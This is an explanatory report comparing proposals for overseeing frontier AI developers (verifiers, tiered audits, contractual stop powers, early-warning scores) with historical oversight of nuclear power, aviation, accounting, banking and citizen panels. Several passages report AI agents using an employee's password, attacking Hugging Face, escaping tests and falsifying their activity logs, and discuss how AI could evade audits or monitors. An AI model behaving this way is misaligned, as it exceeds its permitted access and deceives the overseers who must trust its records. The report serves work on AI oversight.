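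Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to serve the organisations that use AI and the people it affects, as well as frontier developers. They argue that a focus on catastrophe lets developers set the agenda, and cite a draft bill from Anthropic that would allow government action only over an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Wills, by contrast, advises keeping the scope narrow. To stop verifiers from expanding their own remit, Kalkar and colleagues would have legislators decide which uses need checking. Some of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations, which would gain business from a wide remit.

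To prevent leaks, the oversight body would vet verifiers' security, and verifiers would read sensitive files in controlled environments that restrict copying. A verifier that mishandled secrets could lose its approval. Experts' judgment is harder to protect. CDT's essay, which Kalkar and colleagues cite, describes evaluators and developers' staff as sharing social circles and views about AI risk. A pooled fund wouldn't change that. Kalkar and colleagues propose professional certification for evaluators, and hiding test cases in their ordinary work to check how well they perform when they don't know they are being tested.

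The plan may also be too slow. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between leading laboratories' releases at about two months, and they stress that a finding covers only the version and use the verifier examined. That version could easily be replaced before a round of bids, a dispute over access and a retest were finished. Many of the bodies the plan needs, including the fund administrator, do not yet exist.

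### What an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors, companies or non-profits, who would verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. They argue that auditors must look at the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A developer's public chatbot might be well protected, for example, while an internal version has broader permissions and weaker safeguards.

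The four "AI Assurance Levels" indicate how far readers can trust an audit. The lowest relies on an API, the interface outside programs use to send requests to a model. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | API access to several versions, some documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Deliberate concealment; undisclosed models |
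| 2: moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some model internals, sampled logs, incident history, wider interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results; whether staff follow policy in the sampled areas | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety-related messages, with continuous monitoring | Most corner-cutting and concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
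| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A level 1 audit would almost certainly miss the model that used an employee's password, because testing a model through an API doesn't reveal what it has been doing on the company's servers. A level 2 audit would find the incident if it appeared in the company's records or the sampled logs. Auditors would start watching continuously only at level 3. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, because they considered the higher levels not yet feasible in January 2026. They thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments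 began soon. An agreement between the United States and China might need level 4, at which auditors assume that a well-funded company or state is trying to cheat.

Audits can also go out of date, because a developer can change a model's tools or filters a week after the auditors leave. The auditors would therefore list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when one of them changed. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would assume the worst about what it withheld. To limit leaks, they could work on company premises and divide the confidential information among themselves.

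Brundage and colleagues do not settle who should pay for audits, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards alternatives to having the developer pay. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal amounts would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors with other kinds of clients.

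The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. It could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that might carry out the audits, so they may have an interest in the proposal, but this work also taught them how much access auditors need.

### A stop authority by contract

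None of this lets an auditor halt anything, but Rosenbacke and colleagues would give that power to a team inside each laboratory. The team would have the same access as employees, under a contract that developers could sign before any law exists. Participating laboratories would all pay into a common fund run by an independent body. A concern would go first to a named senior person in the company, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

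The contract would list the actions the supervisor can stop:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox.

A named person would hold the power to order a stop, and the chief executive could not dismiss them. Rules would set what evidence a stop requires and how long it can last, and would provide a fast right of appeal. An emergency stop would be short, and only the independent body could extend it. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act.

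This list would not have covered the model that used an employee's password, unless its activity counted as operating outside a sandbox. A short list protects the developer from arbitrary interference but omits anything its drafters did not foresee. Rosenbacke and colleagues also expect that companies will write the triggers so that they never apply, or widen the exceptions to access until they cover everything important. The researchers propose publishing every limit on access and every overruled stop.

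The contract's greatest weakness is that a developer can leave it. A developer facing a stop that could set it back years might withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business, but they accept that only a law will bind an unwilling developer. To avoid putting the first to sign at a disadvantage, the stops would take effect only once a set number of developers had joined. Their precedent is the New York clearing house, an association of banks that, before the United States had a central bank, examined its members and could suspend or expel them.

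The design also relies on the independent body to hear the final appeal and extend emergency stops. But the paper outlines that body as a panel of five to seven people who read companies' answers about who holds control. The panel does not inspect models and has no power to stop anything. Before anyone could sign such a contract, its drafters would have to give the panel more power and technical staff, or create a second body.

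### Early warning for the whole industry

An overseer who watches one developer may not notice that several have the same problem. Critics made a similar complaint about bank supervision after the 2008 financial crisis, and regulators responded with the Basel III rules, which address risks that build up across many banks. Mehta adapts those rules to AI that developers use internally.

Company staff, outside testers and researchers would send reports in a standard format to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each one to a working group on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would have agreed in advance on responses, such as isolating a network or revoking access. If the same trick for bypassing safeguards worked at two laboratories within one reporting period, the clearinghouse would treat it as a warning about the whole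 industry.

Three scores would determine how many precautions a model needs. The first estimates how much damage it could do if it misbehaved:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous systems in the industry, and R is its reach relative to the most widely deployed ones. Both range from 0 to 1. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.5, scores 4.5 × 10²⁵. The same model locked in a sandbox, with a reach of 0.01, scores 9 × 10²³, one-fiftieth as much.

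The second score counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. Mehta provisionally weights full access to a model's internals at 1 and ordinary API access at 0.2, so 500 hours of testing by fully independent testers with only API access count as 100. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A risky, little-tested or unreliable model would face tighter network isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment and more audits, much as a bank with riskier assets must hold more capital. Requirements would also tighten for everyone when capabilities were rising unusually fast.

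The agents that attacked Hugging Face show the difficulty with the first score. They were in internal training and tests, so their official reach would have been small until they broke out. Mehta anticipates this by setting a minimum reach for highly capable models and rescoring a model whenever its reach changes. But rescoring requires someone to notice the change in time, and OpenAI did not.

Developers would also have an incentive to choose flattering numbers. Banks did the same, so Basel rules now require a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and would have each company's own score published beside the standard one. Compliance costs could favour large firms, which can spread them over more revenue. Mehta would scale duties to capability, offer grants and free software to smaller developers,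 and impose the strictest rules on the largest laboratories. Rosenbacke and colleagues, whose proposal faces the same objection, think shared supervisory services would reduce this advantage but not eliminate it.

Mehta's proposal gives more weight to abuse by the state than the others do. A government could use safety reports to spy on companies or punish those that had fallen out of favour. The safeguards would include legal limits on how officials use the data, a ban on collecting model weights or user data, appeals to the courts, and an expiry date by which the legislature must renew the system or let it lapse. These safeguards would make abuse harder to hide, though a government that controlled the legislature could still loosen them.

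Mehta sets out the limits of the bank analogy. Accountants can check a bank's balance sheet, but nobody has an equivalent method for adding up AI capability. No central bank can rescue the system after a failure, and AI can change within weeks. Mehta concedes that the scores could therefore give false assurance, and proposes to test them in simulated emergencies first. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, because the US agencies Mehta has in mind have no power to demand the reports.

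### The proposals side by side

| | Wills: public supervision | Kalkar and colleagues: licensed verifiers | Brundage and colleagues: auditing | Rosenbacke and colleagues: contract | Mehta: early warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseer | Government | A fund administrator, from an approved list | Usually the developer; independent selection at level 4 | Not settled, but not the developer | Government runs the clearinghouse |
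| Who pays | The state; bank regulators usually charge firms fees | Companies, through a compulsory pooled fund | Not settled; someone other than the developer from level 3 | Participating laboratories, through a pooled fund | Not settled |
| What they see | Documents, meetings, staff and internal use | Evidence about one system and its use | From API tests to the whole company, depending on the level | Whatever an employee can see | Standard reports and risk scores |
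| What they publish | Little, if they follow bank supervisors | A short statement on each check, and combined findings | A summary or redacted report | Overruled stops and limits on access | Reports on how officials use the data; developers publish test results |
| What they can stop | Releases and, by revoking a licence, further development | Nothing directly; regulators and courts may act | Nothing, but they can withdraw certification | Listed training runs, releases and uses of agents | Nothing by law during the pilot; later, risky internal uses |
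| Who oversees them | Other agencies and outside reviewers | A separate oversight body | An "auditor of auditors" | An independent body | A mixed board, the courts and the legislature |

The designs could work together. A public supervisor could hold the legal power to stop a model, use a pooled fund to hire auditors for detailed tests, and send warnings to a clearinghouse. The supervisor could then act on the auditors' findings, and a developer could not escape scrutiny by cancelling an auditor's contract. This arrangement would also need many skilled staff, since the supervisor, the auditors and the body that checks the auditors all need people who can read a training log. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, to do some of the audits.

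## Historical cases: inspectors, investigators and auditors in other industries

Nuclear power, aviation, accounting and banking already have overseers much like those proposed for AI, and some have operated for fifty years. Outsiders know them mainly through official inquiries into their failures, because governments rarely investigate when nothing has gone wrong.

### Nuclear power

Until the mid-1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that officials who wanted more reactors would be slow to find fault with them. The oil crisis of 1973 gave Congress another reason to reorganise its energy agencies, though no single accident forced a change. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and left promotion to others.

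The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. The industry funds most of the NRC's work through compulsory fees, so an owner can't remove an inspector by refusing to pay. In 2004 the fees covered $546 million of a $626 million budget, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, the audit office of Congress. The NRC can also fine owners, revoke their licences and order a plant to shut down. By 2004 it had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

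After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, electricity companies set up and paid for a second overseer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends experienced staff, many on loan from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. INPO can't close a plant, and it keeps its grades confidential, but chief executives see how their plants compare, and a poor grade can raise insurance costs. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains that this system had some influence because another serious accident anywhere would have hurt every company, which gave them good reason to put pressure on a careless member. AI developers might also suffer from a rival's accident, but they compete for the same customers, whereas most electricity companies of the time had local monopolies and lost little by helping each other.

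Neither overseer prevented the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002 its owner, FirstEnergy, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the six-inch steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from leaking cooling water had been eating into the steel for at least four years. Only a thin lining, never designed to hold pressure, still kept the water in, and it had begun to bulge. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

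The NRC's inspectors at the plant had seen plenty of signs. Between late 1998 and May 2001, staff cleaned acid deposits from the air coolers 28 times, which they had seldom needed to do before. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000. The inspector didn't recall them, but told GAO that he wouldn't have thought them significant anyway.

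The inspector lacked the specialist knowledge to see what rust and acid meant together, and the NRC's procedures kept the signs from reaching people who had it. Leakage ran at two to four times its old level but stayed well under the legal limit. From 2000, inspectors could report only findings of more than minor significance, so the leak no longer appeared in their reports. The NRC also inspected FirstEnergy less because it considered the company a good performer. In 2026, OpenAI's engineers likewise saw their agents' unauthorised traffic but did not at first understand what it meant.

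In spring 2001, the owner of another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found dangerous cracks in tubes that pass through the reactor lid. The NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or justify waiting, and the owners of nearly all the highest-risk reactors agreed to inspect. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut its reactor down, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February, although the agency's own estimate of the risk was higher than it normally accepts. GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for such a decision and took more than a year to explain the one it made.

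According to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*, the NRC's Inspector General concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about FirstEnergy's finances, and the agency's chairman sharply criticised the finding. If the Inspector General was right, removing the regulator's promotional role in 1974 had not stopped it from protecting the industry's income. The NRC later tightened its inspections of reactor lids and trained its inspectors better. It rejected GAO's advice to write rules for shutdown decisions and to look for early signs of declining safety, which it thought came too close to managing the plants.

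### Aviation

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents in the United States. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974, reasoning that investigators must be free to criticise the officials who regulate flying. Taxpayers fund the board. It can examine wreckage, demand records and publish what it finds, but it can't order anyone to change anything. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has to reply to the board's recommendations, so the public can at least see when it rejects one.

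Air accident investigators depend on flight recorders, which date back to a 1954 design by David Warren in Melbourne. An aircraft has no motive to falsify its recorder, but the AI agents in the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 falsified their own activity logs. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues want a separate monitoring system to record what an agent does.

A crash also led to confidential reporting of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots. The FAA started a reporting scheme, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead, with FAA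 money, and removed the names. NASA can warn the industry about a hazard but can't punish anyone. The FAA waives penalties for most accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how common a hazard is.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has always had too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to manufacturers' employees. For the 737 MAX, Boeing paid and managed the people who certified much of the aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

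The House of Representatives' transportation committee published its final report on the aircraft in September 2020. The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

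Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the checker must be someone other than the party being checked. That lesson fits the aircraft's certification but not the FAA's response to the first crash. After that crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

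### Company accounts

After the stock-market crash of 1929, Congress required companies that sell shares to the public to have an outside auditor check their accounts. The auditor can refuse to approve the accounts, and audits catch many ordinary errors before publication. But the company pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy.

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after overstating its earnings by almost $1 billion over about a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), Andersen had also earned $5.7 million for advice, including on how to account for the partnerships at the centre of the scandal. It was therefore partly checking its own work. Investigators working for Enron's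 board concluded that Andersen had failed in its professional duties and had not brought its concerns about the partnerships to the board.

Fees were probably not the whole explanation, because public officials and market analysts, whom Enron didn't pay to audit it, also missed the trouble. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's staff report *Financial Oversight of Enron* found failures at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and among Wall Street analysts and credit rating agencies. The big accounting firms also reviewed one another's work, and Deloitte passed Andersen in such a review at about the time Enron collapsed.

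Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for it, while the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years, and it can fine firms or bar them from the work. It must publish its inspection results, but criticism of a firm's quality control stays secret for 12 months and becomes public only if the firm fails to fix the problem. The PCAOB released parts of two old reports for that reason in September 2026.

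Inspectors record a serious deficiency when they believe the auditor signed without enough evidence. The percentages of inspected audits with such a deficiency come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
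| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Few AI developers have a public record like this of their safety practices, but the inspection figures are hard to interpret. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, and the mix changes each year, so the PCAOB warns in its *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* against treating the audits as a representative sample. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. In 2025 inspectors faulted 39 of the 312 audits they examined at these six firms, and only one of the 312 led to corrected accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body.

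A falling rate could mean better audits or more lenient inspections. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the four largest firms would have had a combined rate of 14 or 17% if the earlier trend had continued. The rate fell to 8% instead, and he puts the odds that chance explains the fall at one in 14,000. Before the results came out, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members and cut its budget.

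Firms can contest draft findings in private, first with the PCAOB and then with the SEC. Kramer suspects that some did so successfully, though he admits this is speculation. One of his reasons is that the four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas a year earlier they all had the same date. The rate was 12% in 2020, according to figures in Thomson Reuters (2025), so single digits are less surprising than the recent trend suggests. But outsiders cannot compare the drafts with the published reports. An AI oversight body modelled on the PCAOB would need to publish what changed between the draft and the published report, and why.

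### Banking

Credit Suisse's finances were among the most closely watched in Europe when the bank nearly ran out of money in March 2023. The Swiss regulator FINMA, which opened in 2009, supervised it. FINMA had gained tougher rules for large banks after the 2008 financial crisis, when the state had to rescue UBS. The financial industry funds FINMA through fees and levies. FINMA can demand extra capital, restrict a bank's business, bar individuals from the profession and, in extreme cases, withdraw a licence.

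FINMA had about six full-time staff working directly on each of the two largest banks, with many specialists in support, according to its *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023). Private audit firms did much of the detailed checking. Each bank hired its own audit firm, subject to FINMA's approval. The International Monetary Fund had recommended years earlier that FINMA consider appointing these auditors directly.

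Between 2018 and 2022, the Swiss financial regulator FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews of Credit Suisse and listed 382 problems for the bank to fix, 113 of them high-risk or critical. In 2020 it gave the bank its worst risk rating. By 2022 its officials were meeting the bank's leaders several times a month, sometimes several times a week. Yet the scandals and losses continued, and clients eventually withdrew so much money that the government arranged an emergency takeover by UBS.

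FINMA (2023) argued that these figures showed it had exhausted its options and legal powers. An investigating committee of the Swiss Parliament (2024) disagreed in part. It blamed the bank's management for the collapse and found that no official misconduct had caused it, but judged that FINMA's supervision was intensive but not effective enough. Swiss law requires a bank's leaders to offer assurance of proper conduct, and the committee regretted that FINMA had never withdrawn its recognition that this bank's leaders did so. FINMA did lack some tools, though, and FINMA (2024) again asked for the power to impose fines and to intervene earlier.

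FINMA had also made Credit Suisse look healthier than it was. In 2017 it let the bank adopt a new way of valuing its subsidiaries without immediately raising the extra capital this required. Without that relief, the committee found, the bank would have missed its capital requirement slightly in 2021 and by a wide margin in 2022. Lawmakers said the relief had helped it "maintain the guise of sufficient capitalization until the end", as Swissinfo (2024) reported. Only months before the rescue, Credit Suisse had also earned full marks for its wind-down plans, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

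In summer 2022 FINMA told the bank to prepare for an emergency, including a possible sale of the whole company, and by March 2023 FINMA had its own restructuring plan ready. The parliamentary committee credits the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis. But years of findings had not changed how the bank was run, though someone judging by the number of inspections would have thought they had.

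### Fifty older mechanisms

Rosenbacke and colleagues look far beyond these four industries. They collected fifty rules, offices, tools and sayings that people have used to check decisions, from quarantine to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. They then coded each by the question it helps to answer about AI:

| Question | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? | 14 | The "go/no-go" poll before a rocket launch |
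| Who outside checks the decision? | 13 | The annual public test of the Royal Mint's coins |
| What happens when building outruns checking? | 10 | Automatic halts on stock exchanges |
| Why must the answers be public? | 5 | Published company accounts |
| All three of the first questions | 8 | The football referee |

They conclude that almost every mechanism began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest, and that other rules developed around it. They infer that a single AI laboratory could start now by publishing who has the power to stop its work, and that contracts and laws could follow.

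The coding doesn't establish this, because the table gives the idea behind each mechanism and a reference but doesn't record who began it, how it spread or whether it worked. A port could impose quarantine alone, and Toyota could install its andon cord without outside permission, but the Soviet Union and the United States had to agree in 1987 before they could inspect each other's missile sites. The entries also include a failure, the 737 MAX, and a myth, Ulysses tied to the mast.

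The four industries also fit the pattern poorly. Congress passed the laws that created the NRC and the PCAOB and made the accident investigator independent. INPO needed no law, but the whole nuclear industry founded it together after an accident. A laboratory that publishes its arrangements first may still be useful, since others can copy them, but the historical record gives little reason to expect binding powers to follow without a disaster or a determined legislature.

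Rosenbacke and colleagues call their examples only illustrative and point out where the comparison with AI fails. For example, a carmaker can recall a faulty car, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been released. An AI system might also read the checklist its inspectors use and plan around it.

### Limits of the historical evidence

People mostly study famous cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues ranked theirs by how familiar they would be to a general reader, and Enron and the 737 MAX are famous because they went so badly. If an inspector at another plant had recognised the rust in time, the owner would have replaced the lid and Congress would have had no reason to order an inquiry. We therefore can't learn from four well-known failures how often inspectors succeed, or whether the industries would have done worse without them.

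The effect of any one overseer is also hard to isolate, because governments and companies tend to change many things after a disaster. After Three Mile Island, electricity companies founded INPO while the NRC tightened its rules and operators got better training. The law that created the PCAOB also made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Better engines, navigation and simulators also made flying safer, so accident investigations explain only part of the improvement.

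These industries at least broadly agreed on what failure looked like. People can count crashes per million flights, corrected accounts and bank collapses, and track whether the numbers fall over the years. Measures meant to give earlier warning were less reliable. For example, Davis-Besse stayed below its leakage limit, and Credit Suisse officially met its capital requirement.

There is no agreed count of AI failures, and developers hold most of the evidence. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack in July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. An outsider counting Anthropic's known incidents before that search would have missed all four.

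## Historical cases: citizens and parliaments in decisions about technology

Politicians usually decide whether to allow a technology and on what terms, and inspectors and auditors check the work after it has been allowed. Since the 1970s, several governments have tried bringing in technical advisers or ordinary citizens to help with these decisions. Five attempts in the United States, Denmark and Britain had powers ranging from only writing reports to closing a clinic.

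### An adviser to Congress

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it early notice of the good and bad effects of new technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes its board as six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties. OTA could start a study if a committee chair or the board asked for one, or if its director proposed one after consulting the board. It had a right to information from government departments, and the board could subpoena witnesses and documents. But its reports set out options without recommending one, and nobody had to act on them.

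OTA produced about 750 reports and papers. It had a staff limit of 143 in its last decade, and its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995. Even its supporters complained that it was slow. A study generally took 18 months to two years, and sometimes Congress had already decided the issue by then.

Some Republicans also thought the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was biased, and its board, split evenly between the parties, couldn't settle such disputes. In a 1984 review, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality control but accused its staff of trying to discredit President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, replied decades later that the technology plainly wouldn't work as claimed and OTA had said so.

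One director, Russell Peterson, tried to give OTA its own agenda. According to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*, the board resented this and he lasted barely a year. His successor went back to answering committees' requests, which satisfied the board but left OTA dependent on it.

Republicans won both houses in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an easy agency to cut first. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of its budget, called its service invaluable but said other agencies could do the same work. Congress funded only its shutdown, and it closed in September 1995. The law that created OTA is still in force. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final budget left the money out.

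### Denmark's citizen panels

Denmark's parliament, the Folketing, set up a temporary technology board in 1986 and replaced it in 1995 with the Danish Board of Technology, which had no end date. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill that abolished the board, reprints the 1995 act. A minister appointed the board's 11 governors, but had to choose seven from people nominated by bodies such as unions, employers and research councils. Members of parliament could not be governors. The governors chose their own topics, and the act required them to favour methods that involved the public directly.

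The best known of these methods was the consensus conference. About 15 citizens spent two weekends learning about a subject and preparing questions. They then questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a report that all of them could accept. The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and farming. Parliament later excluded genetically modified animals from its first biotechnology research programme. The panel probably contributed to that decision, but politicians had no duty to follow its advice or even to reply.

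In November 2011 every party in parliament agreed to add 300 million kroner to a reserve for research, and to pay for part of it by ending the board's grant of 10.5 million kroner a year, about 3.5% of the increase. The bill contains no criticism of the board's work. Directors of similar offices across Europe protested in an open letter that many countries looked to Denmark for inspiration (EPTA, 2011), but parliament abolished the board.

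EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, in an entry that reads like the board's own account, identifies a decade of politics divided between left and right as the cause. Politicians in the two blocs talked to each other less, so they had less use for independent assessments and asked for far fewer hearings. The board survived as a non-profit foundation funded by paid projects, with rules to protect its independence from funders. It expected to earn about 9 million kroner a year, nearly as much as the old grant. But it now has to find a funder for a topic before studying it, so a subject that makes every possible client uncomfortable may go unexamined.

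### Britain's debate on genetically modified crops

The British government consulted far more people in 2003, but only once. It was deciding whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially, and it promised to take the public's views into account (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*). The debate, called "GM Nation?", ran for six weeks that summer under an independent steering board whose members held a wide range of views on GM crops.

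Its official evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, describe six national meetings with about 1,000 participants, some 40 regional ones and more than 600 local ones. An estimated 20,000 people attended in all, and the organisers collected 36,553 questionnaires. Because anyone could turn up or fill in a form, the organisers also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population. They met in small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject on their own, then met again. The steering board could compare their views with those of the volunteers.

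The evaluators also put the debate's questions to a representative sample of the public, and found that the volunteers were more negative about GM food than the country as a whole. The summary of a House of Commons committee's report, *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), similarly calls the debate "an opportunity missed" that reached few people beyond a self-selecting group with existing views. The committee blamed the government for providing too little money and setting an "absurdly tight deadline". The government's economic and scientific reviews and the results of its farm trials came out too late to inform the discussion.

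Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had a minor influence on policy. In March 2004 the government approved one type of GM maize in principle and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape, relying mainly on the farm trials. The decision partly matched what sceptical participants wanted, but for different reasons. The evaluators worked unpaid because the steering board had no money for them, and they received the final list of objectives only after the first preparatory workshop. Several objectives, such as running an "innovative" debate, could not be measured, so it would have been hard to show that the government had failed to meet them.

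Levidow (2009) asks who is holding whom accountable in state-sponsored exercises of this kind. In GM Nation?, ministers controlled the budget, the timetable and the final decision, so the participants had no way to hold them accountable.

### The Cambridge review board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1974 leading researchers called for a halt to the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 scientists from many countries met at Asilomar in California to discuss the hazards. They broadly agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk.

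An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines, which NIH issued in June 1976. They also required each institution to have its own biosafety committee. In *Dealing With Experts*, an article in a left-wing science magazine, Park and Thacher (1977) complained that most of the scientists who wrote the guidelines already used the technique or planned to. NIH could threaten to withdraw a university's funding, but it had no similar power over private companies.

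That summer Harvard's plan for a "P3" laboratory, with the second-highest of four levels of physical containment, alarmed people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After two crowded hearings the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it. The council also asked for a review board.

The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and, in his view, few people who knew the subject had an open mind. Instead he picked residents "from different walks of life". They included a nurse,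 a businessman, a structural engineer and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, so the board was not entirely lay. The city's health commissioner, who was the first chair, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left eight voting members.

The board could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety reports. Its formal task was only to advise whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. Sullivan gave it two months, but it took more than four. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

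In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead with more safeguards than NIH required. It wanted P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of bacteria that would rarely survive outside the laboratory. It also wanted training for all laboratory staff, checks on whether the bacteria were living in workers' intestines, and at least one outsider on each university's safety committee.

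The council did not have to accept the recommendations, but in February it voted 9–0 to make them law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned the most hazardous experiments and created a permanent committee to review proposals, visit laboratories and set up a way for staff to report violations. The fine for breaking the rules was $200 a day, a small sum for Harvard, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

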